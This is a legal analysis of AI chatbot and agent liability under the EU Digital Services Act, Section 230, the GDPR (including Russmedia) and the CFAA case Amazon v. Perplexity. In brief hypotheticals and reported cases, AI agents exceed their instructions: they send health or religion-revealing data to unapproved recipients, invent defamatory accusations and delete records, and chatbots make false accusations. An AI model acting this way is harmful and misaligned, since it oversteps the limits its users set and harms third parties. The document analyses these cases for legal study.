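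The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Before the decision, an official said in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send a user to a website. The official added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is.

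The designation therefore rests on web search, and the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the 159.1 million users of the search function are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. They compare the decision with the one on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network, not its messaging. However, OpenAI must assess risks from both the search engine and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting chat as a related system.

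The same uncertainty affects AI agents. An AI agent that searches the web for a hotel resembles the service that the Commission designated. Booking the room and writing to the manager have little to do with searching, and the Commission did not mention such actions in its explanation. A regulator could still examine them as related systems if Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading is right.

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which takes it to the turn of the year. It will then have the following duties:

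- assess the risks that its service poses to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, every year and before it launches features likely to have a critical effect on those risks
- take measures to reduce those risks, and submit to independent audits
- give approved researchers access to data
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows

The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* puts the maximum fine at 6 per cent of global revenue. The law firm Slaughter and May expects risk assessment to be harder for AI companies than for established platforms because their models and features change quickly. Letting a chatbot make payments, for example, might well require a new assessment before launch.

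### Duties without the exemption

None of these duties comes with immunity for what ChatGPT writes. The DSA's preamble treats a provider's duties and its liability as separate questions. The exemptions from liability cover three activities: acting as a conduit, caching (keeping temporary copies to speed up later delivery) and hosting. Searching is not one of them. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, the Council of the EU wanted to make search engines a separate kind of intermediary with the same protection as caching services, but the final act left this out. To be exempt, a search engine must therefore show that it meets the conditions of one of the three exemptions for the information in dispute.

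A German case against Google illustrates the difference. Google Search, a designated search engine since 2023, now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its links. Some of these summaries falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reports that the AI had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against Google as a direct infringer. The order is preliminary and comes from a lower court, but the court's reasoning is consistent with what even Lorente and Gardhouse accept about output.

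Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo start from the same point but reach a different recommendation. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), they explain that EU law gave intermediaries special treatment because they lacked editorial control over other people's material. The user of a generative service supplies only the prompt, and the service generates the answer, so in their view the service looks more like a publisher than a host and fits the DSA badly.

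Bassini and Palumbo nevertheless favour applying the DSA to generative AI, or writing similar rules for it. Providers would have to assess risks, be transparent and respond to notices of illegal content. In exchange, they would get a host's protection from liability, even for output. Bassini and Palumbo argue that this would avoid strict liability for the products of a "black box" and encourage European companies to compete.

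Lorente and Gardhouse try to fit ChatGPT into the existing categories so that the duties apply. Bassini and Palumbo doubt that it fits, and would offer immunity to make the duties acceptable. To their credit, they acknowledge that protecting output would be a policy choice. Their proposal is less convincing for small providers, which they expect to benefit especially. The heaviest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million users, so a small company would receive the protection but have much lighter duties.

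Notice-and-takedown rules work tolerably for a chatbot's text, but they would not address much of the harm from AI agents, and some victims would also lose their remedy. A hotel manager defamed by an AI-written email would usually have no damages claim against the provider unless it had ignored a notice, and her employer would already have received the email. After an unwanted purchase or a cancelled booking, the provider would have nothing to take down.

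### Section 230 and the creation of content

The United States gives hosts broader immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Unlike the DSA, it generally still protects a service that leaves material up after a complaint. It is the usual defence to defamation claims, but it does not cover intellectual property claims, so it would not help with the photograph in the hotel brochure.

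A service's immunity under Section 230 depends on who provided the information. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, quotes the statute's definition of an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A user and a service can therefore both be content providers for the same statement, in which case the service loses its immunity for it.

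Almost any website contributes something to what its users post, so the courts needed a way to separate harmless help from authorship. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Under its 2008 *Roommates.com* decision, an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's post keeps the immunity. An editor who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a work of art loses it, because the deletion turns an innocent message into a libel.

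US courts have been more tolerant of selection than the CJEU was in *Coyote*. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes a 2019 decision that section 230 protected Facebook even though its algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users, because Facebook had not created the content. But in 2024 another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, refused immunity to TikTok after its recommendation system showed a child a video of a dangerous "blackout challenge".

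Generative AI raises the issue of authorship more directly. *Bouck v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, arose from a fraud involving shares in the Chinese company China Liberal Education Holdings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the fraudsters advertised investment groups on Facebook and Instagram, and that the advertisements led to WhatsApp groups. The victims blamed Meta partly because its tools had helped produce the advertisements. One tool automatically optimised an advertisement and chose its format, and Meta also offered generative AI to enhance the text.

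In *Bouck*, Chief Judge Seeborg found a factual dispute over whether Meta's contribution was material, and allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud to continue. *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense* (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026) reports that on the same day he reached a different conclusion about section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, which also concerned allegedly fraudulent advertisements. But the court dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law displaced the victims' claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

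In *Bouck*, the fraudsters supplied the original advertisement, whereas a chatbot or AI agent may write the whole text. Its provider can still argue that the software only "remixes" information from its training data, which other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this defense should fail if the false statement did not exist until the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they have come across before, and this does not excuse them from libel.

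The material contribution test gives sensible results for an AI agent if a court looks at each statement separately:

| What the AI agent does | Who supplied the unlawful part | Likely result under section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes a false review word for word | The reviewer | A good argument for immunity, unless the court treats the selection as the provider's own speech |
| Corrects the grammar of a libel that the user dictated | The user | A good argument for immunity |
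| Summarises honest reviews and adds a false accusation | The AI agent | Immunity unlikely |
| Invents an accusation while carrying out a general instruction to "get my money back" | The AI agent | Immunity unlikely |

These are predictions. In August 2026 Crowell & Moring still described whether section 230 applies to recent generative AI products as a question of first impression, meaning one the courts had yet to settle. Recent cases have proceeded on other grounds. In July Judge Adams in Delaware let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his claim that Google's chatbot Bard had made false accusations against him, including of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge saw "a new frontier for defamation law" but considered ordinary defamation precedents sufficient at that stage.

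Claimants can also challenge the design of the software instead of its words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 Florida case about a chatbot's alleged harm to a minor, the court found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care because the risks were foreseeable. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the court declined to rule at that stage on defences that depended on treating the defendants as publishers. This approach suits AI agents, whose most expensive mistakes may not be statements. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer does not need to treat the provider as a publisher to bring a claim.

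Section 230 has also become less useful at the start of a lawsuit. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply it. The court regarded section 230 as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises this distinction, and *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) warns of long and costly cases for both large and small services. Providers of AI agents are especially exposed to these costs because whether their software materially contributed to a statement is often a question of fact. A provider may therefore have to go through a full trial before an appeals court considers whether it was immune.

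## The provider as a data processor

Conduit and host status protect a provider from liability for other people's information. Processor status protects it less, because a processor has legal duties of its own, but most of the duties fall on another organisation, the controller. A company that rents out an AI agent to employers therefore has good reason to prefer being a processor. If the agent uses an employee's passport details, the employer, as controller, has to justify the use, tell the employee about it and deal with any objection.

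### Controllers, joint controllers and processors

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a controller, such as the brewery, determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, "alone or jointly with others". A processor, such as the payroll company, is a separate person or organisation that processes the data on the controller's behalf. Processing includes collecting, consulting, storing, sharing and deleting data, so it covers almost every step an AI agent takes with information about an identifiable person.

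Under Article 26, controllers that determine the purposes and means of processing together are joint controllers. They must agree how to divide their responsibilities, but the people whose data they process can exercise their rights against any of them.

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor needs a written contract with the controller, may process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, and must delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also keep the data secure and report breaches to the controller, and regulators can fine it for failing to do so. The controller needs a legal basis for the processing and must be able to demonstrate that the whole operation complies with the GDPR.

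The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how to tell these roles apart in its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The roles depend on what each party actually does, so a contract that calls a company a processor does not make it one. The same company can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. A controller does not need access to the data, so an employer can be the controller of bookings whose details exist only on the provider's servers.

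Parties can be joint controllers even if they decide separately, provided their decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen without both. In *Fashion ID*, a retailer put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The CJEU treated the retailer and Facebook as joint controllers of the collection and transmission, which served the economic interests of both. The retailer was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards. A company that is merely paid for a service has no purpose of its own in the processing, so it remains a processor.

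### Essential and non-essential means

Only a controller can decide the purpose of the processing. A processor can make some decisions about the means, and the EDPB separates the essential means, which the controller must decide, from the non-essential ones, which it may leave to the processor. The essential means are closely linked to the purpose and scope of the processing:

- which data to process
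- how long to process them
- who may have access to them
- whose data to process

Non-essential means are practical matters, such as the type of software or specific security measures. A payroll company can choose its own software and remain a processor, as long as it stays within the employer's instructions. The bank that makes the payments is a controller, because it decides which data it needs and how long to store them.

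A provider can be a processor even if it designs the service itself. One example in the guidelines is a large cloud company that offers standard storage on take-it-or-leave-it terms. It is still a processor if it stores the data solely for its customers. But the customer, as controller, must receive a detailed description of the service and actively approve how it works, and the processor cannot later change the essential elements without the controller's approval.

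If a processor infringes the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing. The EDPB gives the example of a fictional marketing company, MarketinZ, which receives a client's customer database to advertise the client's products but also uses it to develop its own business. MarketinZ's contract describes it as a processor, but it is a controller for the additional use, which infringes the GDPR.

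### The case that nothing changes

Regulators have so far tried to fit AI agents into these rules. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, starts from the position that an AI agent is a means of processing, like any other system an organisation might choose. Its guide *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026) applies this position to an example in which an AI agent finds a business trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks transport routes, exchange rates, the weather and the news, buys the tickets and sends the employee the itinerary.

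An office assistant could do all this with the same data and services, or the employer could hire a travel agency. The AEPD considers the data protection analysis the same in all three cases. It therefore recommends starting with the people or companies that would do the job without AI, to avoid the "technological fog" that mentioning agentic AI can cause. An employer that runs an AI agent entirely on its own systems is like an employer with an office assistant. If it rents the whole AI agent as a service, the provider is a processor, like the travel agency.

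The comparison is of limited help because the EDPB's own examples treat travel agencies as controllers. In one, a fictional agency called ExploreMore arranges trips for individual customers and sends their data to airlines and hotels, and each company is a controller for its own part. A taxi company whose website lets businesses book rides for their staff is also a controller, because its service is transport and it decides without instructions which data to collect and how long to keep them. The AEPD assumes an agency "hired as a data processor", but a provider would need to establish that it is a processor.

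A provider could better compare itself to another example in the guidelines, a call centre that answers a company's customers. The call centre uses its own software and infrastructure but is a processor because it handles the data only to give the support its client has bought. An AI provider likewise mainly sells the handling of information, not a separate service such as taxi rides. But the comparison fails if the provider, like the taxi company, decides which data to collect and how long to keep them.

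In January 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI that sets out "early thoughts" rather than formal guidance. The report states that organisations are responsible for the compliance of the agentic AI they "develop, deploy or integrate", which could include providers as well as their customers. One new risk it lists is the difficulty of working out who is controller and who is processor along the supply chain. Another is that organisations will define their purposes too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended tasks. The ICO thus keeps the existing categories but is less confident than the AEPD about how easily they apply.

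Reed and colleagues argue on legal grounds that the organisation using an AI agent should be held responsible. A controller decides the purposes and means of processing. They argue that choosing an AI agent that can decide these itself is already a decision about purposes and means, and that the agent's later actions cannot be separated from that decision. The controller therefore cannot escape liability by saying that the software acted autonomously.

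They support this with several regulators' decisions. In March 2023 the Italian authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, which was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis. Regulators in France, the UK, Italy and Greece held Clearview AI responsible for software that had scraped and indexed more than three billion facial images. The Dutch regulator rejected the Dutch tax authority's argument that no human had decided to discriminate when its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters.

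These decisions are strong evidence that autonomy is no defence, but weaker evidence of how responsibility is divided between a provider and its customer. This is because each regulator acted against the organisation that ran the system, which in the first two cases had also built it.

Reed and colleagues also acknowledge that the controller's duty is less strict in practice than on paper. Regulators publish guidance, and an organisation that follows it will often face only an order to do better in future. Governance can reduce risks but cannot eliminate them, so a heavy penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. They consider the result a standard of due diligence, stricter than reasonable care but short of an absolute obligation. Microsoft funded the research, and an argument for holding customers responsible suits companies that sell AI. However, they also call for regulation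 to reach further up the supply chain, which would not suit those companies.

### Relationships with outside services

A single task can involve many companies besides the provider. The AEPD wants the controller to document the flow of data and identify each company's role, unless the AI agent runs locally and uses no outside services.

| What the AI agent does | Example | Role of the outside company |
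|---|---|---|
| Looks up information that is not personal, without identifying the user | Opening hours or share prices | None under data protection law |
| Sends information that is not personal to a service that will work on it | A text for translation | None, unless the service links the request to a user, for instance to save the context of a conversation. It is then a processor |
| Sends personal data to such a service as part of the task | An employee's itinerary for translation | Processor |
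| Obtains personal data from another organisation | A rental company's billing records for an employee who hired a car | Controller, disclosing data to another controller |
| Passes personal data to another organisation | A clinic sends an insurer details of treatment that the insurer covers | Depends on the existing relationship. The insurer is a controller |
| Runs as a service that another company supplies | An employer rents a complete travel AI agent | Processor |

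The table works well if the controller knows in advance which services the AI agent will use. It is harder to apply when the agent searches for services while it works. Suppose an employee's medical certificate is in Portuguese, and a rented AI agent finds an online translation service and sends it the document. The translation company is a processor under the third row. Because the provider's AI agent brought it in, it would probably be a sub-processor, meaning a processor that another processor engages.

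A processor cannot engage a sub-processor without the controller's written permission. If that permission is general, the processor must tell the controller about each new sub-processor early enough for the controller to object. The processor must also impose its own data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the controller for the sub-processor's performance. An AI agent that finds a translator and sends it the certificate within seconds gives the controller no time to object, and there may be no suitable contract with the translator.

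The AEPD proposes restricting the AI agent in advance, for example with a list of approved services. It also warns that an AI agent might give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf just to access a service such as a news site, which could create a relationship with a new controller without the user's knowledge. The AEPD wants some form of control before an AI agent can give such consent. These precautions are sensible, but they preserve the provider's status as a processor by removing some of the freedom that makes an AI agent useful.

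### When the AI agent chooses the data and the recipients

Which data to process and who receives them are both essential means, and they are among the decisions people most often leave to an AI agent. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list and process the data of everyone on it, or ask the organiser about the one employee. The AEPD says that, for a person and an AI agent alike, the outcome depends on how the organisation designed the task and what instructions it gave.

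That is true if someone anticipated the question. If the instruction was only to "sort out the conference", the AI agent may choose between the two methods, and so decide whether to process one person's data or that of several hundred people.

The deployer's best answer is that it does not have to approve each recipient individually. The EDPB defines the essential means largely by category, including the categories of recipients and of people whose data are processed. An employer can therefore decide that its AI agent may send employees' names and passport numbers to airlines and hotels, and let the agent pick the hotel. The provider remains a processor because the employer has decided the essential means and the agent chooses only within those limits. The solution autonomy described earlier is compatible with the provider being a processor as long as the deployer has set such limits.

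With an open-ended goal, there may be no such limits. In the Davos case, the AI agent had to work out which people might be useful and contact them. A company that gave the same instruction would have decided the purpose, but would hardly have approved the categories of recipients. Under Reed and colleagues' argument, the company approved whatever the agent chose by deciding to use it. This makes the company answerable, which helps the people whose data the agent used. But it fits poorly with the EDPB's guidelines, which require the controller to be fully informed about the means, because the company cannot be informed about a choice the software has not yet made.

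Their argument also does not show that the deployer is the only controller. If the provider's own settings led the agent to send out more data than necessary, the provider influenced the essential means too. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation that chooses another company's tool for its own purposes probably decides the means jointly with that company. But joint control also requires both to take part in determining the purposes, and a provider that only wants its fee can argue that it took no part in this.

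The same issue arises when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose an employer limits its AI agent to dealing with airlines and hotels, but the agent sends an employee's dietary requirements, which could reveal her religion, to the organiser of a conference dinner. Unlike MarketinZ, the provider has not decided to exploit the data, and none of its staff know about the message. The provider can plausibly argue that Article 28(10) does not apply, because the agent was still pursuing the employer's purpose. But the guidelines also state that a processor can be liable or fined for acting outside the controller's lawful instructions, so the provider may be held responsible for the message even if it remains a processor.

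### Reuse by the provider

A provider has a much weaker claim to be a processor if it uses the data for its own purposes. The AEPD gives retraining language models as an example of a purpose unrelated to the original controller's. Suppose a provider runs a travel AI agent for an employer, keeps records of the agent's conversations, and uses them to train its next model. The provider may be a processor for the bookings, but it is a controller for the training, because it alone decided to train the model and benefits from it.

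The AEPD accepts that such reuse may be legitimate, and expects the deployer to examine the provider's terms and consider alternatives. If the terms openly allow training, the provider is a controller for that purpose from the start, and each company needs a legal basis for its part. If the contract limits the provider to the employer's instructions, the reuse is an infringement and Article 28(10) applies. In either case, the provider cannot rely on its status as the employer's processor.

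AI agents make reuse more tempting because they accumulate so much information in one place. The AEPD points out that a language model serving several tasks may log the prompts and inferences from all of them. The logs can then contain information about an organisation's staff, its customers and people unconnected to either. An AI agent's memory can also mix purposes. If a customer-service AI agent stores one customer's complaint to handle later complaints better, the AEPD would ask whether it needs to keep that customer's personal data, and what legal basis there is for using the data in someone else's case.

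The provider's status is less clear if it has instructed its AI agent to prefer hotels that pay it a commission. According to the EDPB, payment for a service is not a purpose of its own, so an ordinary subscription fee would not make the provider a controller. But the prospect of a commission affects which company receives the traveller's name and card details, and the deployer has not agreed to hotels being chosen on that basis. The provider would then have influenced an essential means for its own benefit, and could well be a controller for at least that disclosure.

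### Private users

All these arguments assume that the AI agent works for an organisation. Article 2 of the GDPR excludes processing by individuals in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". Heyneman may not have qualified for this exemption, since a speaking slot at Davos is not a household matter, but many users of personal AI agents will qualify.

A woman asks an AI agent to organise her father's seventieth birthday party. The agent reads her emails, collects her relatives' addresses, finds an old message that mentions her uncle's diabetes, and tells the restaurant about it. She probably has no duties to her uncle under the GDPR, which exempts household activities. A human planner she hired would have duties to him, because planning parties for clients is not the planner's own household activity.

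The exemption does not extend to the provider either. The preamble to the GDPR states that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household processing, but it does not explain how to tell which of the two a provider is. The provider can argue that "processors" must refer to companies in its position, and that it only follows the woman's instructions. If so, nobody has the controller's duties, and nobody has to tell the uncle about the use of his health data or show a legal basis for it.

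The EDPB's guidelines support treating the provider as a controller. The EDPB says the term should be read broadly to avoid gaps in protection, and it treats ExploreMore, which arranges trips for individuals, as a controller. But it accepts that an email company is not the controller of the personal data in its customers' messages if it only transmits them, and that the controller is then normally the person from whom the message originates. The woman, however, did not write the message to the restaurant and may have forgotten about the diabetes.

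Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, including health data, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent, which the uncle has not given. If the provider is a controller, it may have no lawful way to read the old email, let alone pass on its contents. If it is a processor, the task is easier to carry out, but the uncle loses most of his protection. The AEPD's travel example does not help here, because the AEPD excludes domestic use from its guide, noting only that such use may also have compliance implications.

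### Russmedia and the limits of the hosting exemption

A provider that is a controller might claim the exemption for hosts. The CJEU rejected this defence for an online marketplace on 2 December 2025, in a case that began with an anonymous advertisement.

Russmedia Digital owns publi24.ro, a Romanian website for classified advertisements. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an unidentified person posted an advertisement there on 1 August 2018 claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her telephone number and photographs, used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but by then it had appeared on other websites, where it remained accessible.

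A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded the woman 7,000 euros. On appeal, a second court ruled for Russmedia, which it regarded as only a hosting service that was not liable for its users' content. The woman appealed again, and the Court of Appeal of Cluj referred the case to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. The company also had its own purposes. EU Law Analysis (2025) quotes the Court's point that a marketplace may publish data for commercial purposes that go beyond its service to the advertiser. Russmedia's terms let it copy, modify, translate and distribute users' content and transfer it to partners. A comment in the Norwegian law journal Lov&Data (2026) adds that the company determined important aspects of how advertisements reached people, such as their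 presentation and visibility. Russmedia and the anonymous advertiser were therefore joint controllers, although they had never made a decision together.

As a controller, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, Russmedia had to refuse publication unless the person described had given explicit consent or another exception applied. It also had to take measures to stop other websites from copying such advertisements.

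The Court held that the exemptions in the e-Commerce Directive could not relieve Russmedia of these obligations. Russmedia removed the content within an hour, as the hosting exemption encourages, but this did not satisfy a duty that applied before publication. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that a controller also cannot rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the DSA against its GDPR duties. More broadly, Conventus Law reads the judgment as suggesting that the GDPR takes precedence over other digital regulations.

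Russmedia's terms gave the company unusually broad rights, and Reed Smith says it is unclear how much the finding of joint control depended on them. It says platforms with narrower terms could argue that they are not joint controllers. A provider of AI agents could make this argument if it gave up any right to reuse its customers' data. It could also argue that Russmedia published the advertisement to the world as part of its own business, whereas an AI agent's email to a hotel goes to one recipient and serves the customer's purpose.

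The Court's other reasons are less favourable to providers. An AI agent can have more influence over what happens to personal data than a classified advertising site, since it may write the message and choose who receives it. The risk of being treated as a controller is greatest if the provider also publishes the result, for instance on its own marketplace where the AI agent writes and ranks users' listings. The provider would then closely resemble Russmedia but, unlike Russmedia, would also have drafted the text.

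Checking for sensitive data in advance might be easier for such a provider than for Russmedia, which received advertisements written by strangers. The provider's own software writes the message, so the provider could add a step that checks it for health data or details of someone's sex life before sending it. Establishing consent would be harder. Even if the software detects that a message mentions an uncle's diabetes, the provider would still need to ask the uncle for his consent.

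## The AI agent as the user's tool

Even a processor has some duties, but if an AI agent is only its user's tool, the provider may not be legally responsible at all for what the agent does. In August 2026 a US appeals court took this view of an AI agent made by Perplexity, whose web browser can shop for its users, after Amazon sued to keep the agent out of its store.

### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity's browser, Comet, works much like Google Chrome but has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Comet can log in to a user's Amazon account, view products and start a purchase.

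According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store, and repeated this once the Assistant appeared there. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers, reports from the complaint that Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025 and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. Perplexity answered with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation", and Amazon sued on 4 November.

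Much of the dispute was about identification. A browser normally sends each website a "user-agent string", a short text identifying the software making the request. Amazon wanted the string to show when the Assistant was active so that it could block the Assistant. Perplexity declined, and Amazon alleged in its complaint that Comet identified itself as Chrome.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a CFAA claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon's customers had agreed to let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon argued that it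 had not agreed and that the computers were its own.

### How the Assistant reaches Amazon

The outcome depended on which computer did what. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and four other organisations submitted in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, while the AI models run on Perplexity's servers. If a user asks for a kettle, for example, the parts work together as follows.

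1. The browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

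The user's password and her cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a logged-in customer, stay on her computer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, but they determine the steps that the user's computer takes on Amazon's website.

### The injunction and Power Ventures

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the court decides the case. It barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained there. She found the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

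Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that showed a person's contacts and updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, Power also used their Facebook data to send messages advertising itself, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

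In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Jeff Wu (2026) compares the service in this view to a friend the user sends shopping. The shop can welcome the user and still turn the friend away. On that reasoning, Amazon had a strong case because it had refused the Assistant entry repeatedly and in writing.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit suspended it while considering the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

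### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The judges considered both views at the appeal hearing. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that a 1986 law was not written with AI in mind, and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

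On 4 August 2026 the three judges unanimously vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith began the opinion by asking who accessed Amazon. The court in *Power Ventures* had discussed at length whether Power had authorisation, but had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook.

The Supreme Court had defined access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered directly. Amazon argued that it had entered through the Assistant, which shopped like an efficient human while Perplexity's servers directed it. The court rejected this argument in four steps:

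- **The statute concerns persons.** It punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person.
- **The Assistant is not a person.** However advanced it may be, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot itself be the one who accesses Amazon.
- **The user is the person who accesses Amazon.** She does so with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities alone do not amount to entering Amazon's servers.
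- **Doubts favour the defendant.** The CFAA creates crimes as well as civil claims, so the court resolved any ambiguity against liability, under what US lawyers call the rule of lenity. It feared that Amazon's reading could make users criminals too, for helping Perplexity to gain access. It also considered that reading far removed from the statute's purpose of preventing break-ins.

The first two steps rule out the Assistant as a defendant, but they do not settle whose tool it is. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the definition the court cited, under which "whoever" includes companies. Perplexity is therefore a person for this purpose, and a company, like an individual, can use a tool to break into a computer. The user supplied the goal and Perplexity's servers supplied the steps for reaching it, and the court treated the Assistant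 as the user's tool largely because her browser contacted Amazon.

The claim under California law failed for the same reason, though the court's reasoning here is harder to follow. California defines access more broadly, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. The court said the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access. But a company whose servers select each click arguably causes input to Amazon's computers, even if the clicks come from someone else's browser.

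The court also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon feared that the Assistant would worsen the shopping experience and damage Amazon's reputation, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant they had chosen. They added that the public interest weighed against an injunction because it would leave shoppers with less choice and hold back a new technology.

### The limits of the ruling and what followed

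Smith wrote in the opinion, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The holding covers only the meaning of "access" in the two statutes, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service.

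ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss. The court did not finally decide who accessed Amazon either, because on an appeal against a preliminary injunction it only had to judge whether Amazon was likely to win.

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. Amazon argued in its petition that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September and left the panel's ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's claims continued in the district court, where evidence about how Perplexity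 controls the Assistant could still change the result.

### The best case for the tool view

EFF argues on technical grounds that a browser has always been the user's software, whoever wrote it, and that automating some of the clicks does not make its developer the one connecting to the website. Perplexity made a similar comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed Amazon's computers.

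The history of the statute supports a narrow reading. EFF recalls that Congress passed the CFAA's predecessor in 1984, partly in response to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A congressional committee compared the conduct it wanted to ban to "breaking and entering". A customer who uses software to log in to her own account with her own password and buy a kettle is doing something quite different.

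EFF also warns that if the law made developers responsible for every visit their users make, website owners could threaten to sue the developers of password managers, or of screen readers for people with visual impairments. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which let people customise how Facebook looked, with claims under anti-hacking laws.

The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it retrieves information at her request, with her consent and within her own access rights. On this view, only the user acts for the purposes of the CFAA.

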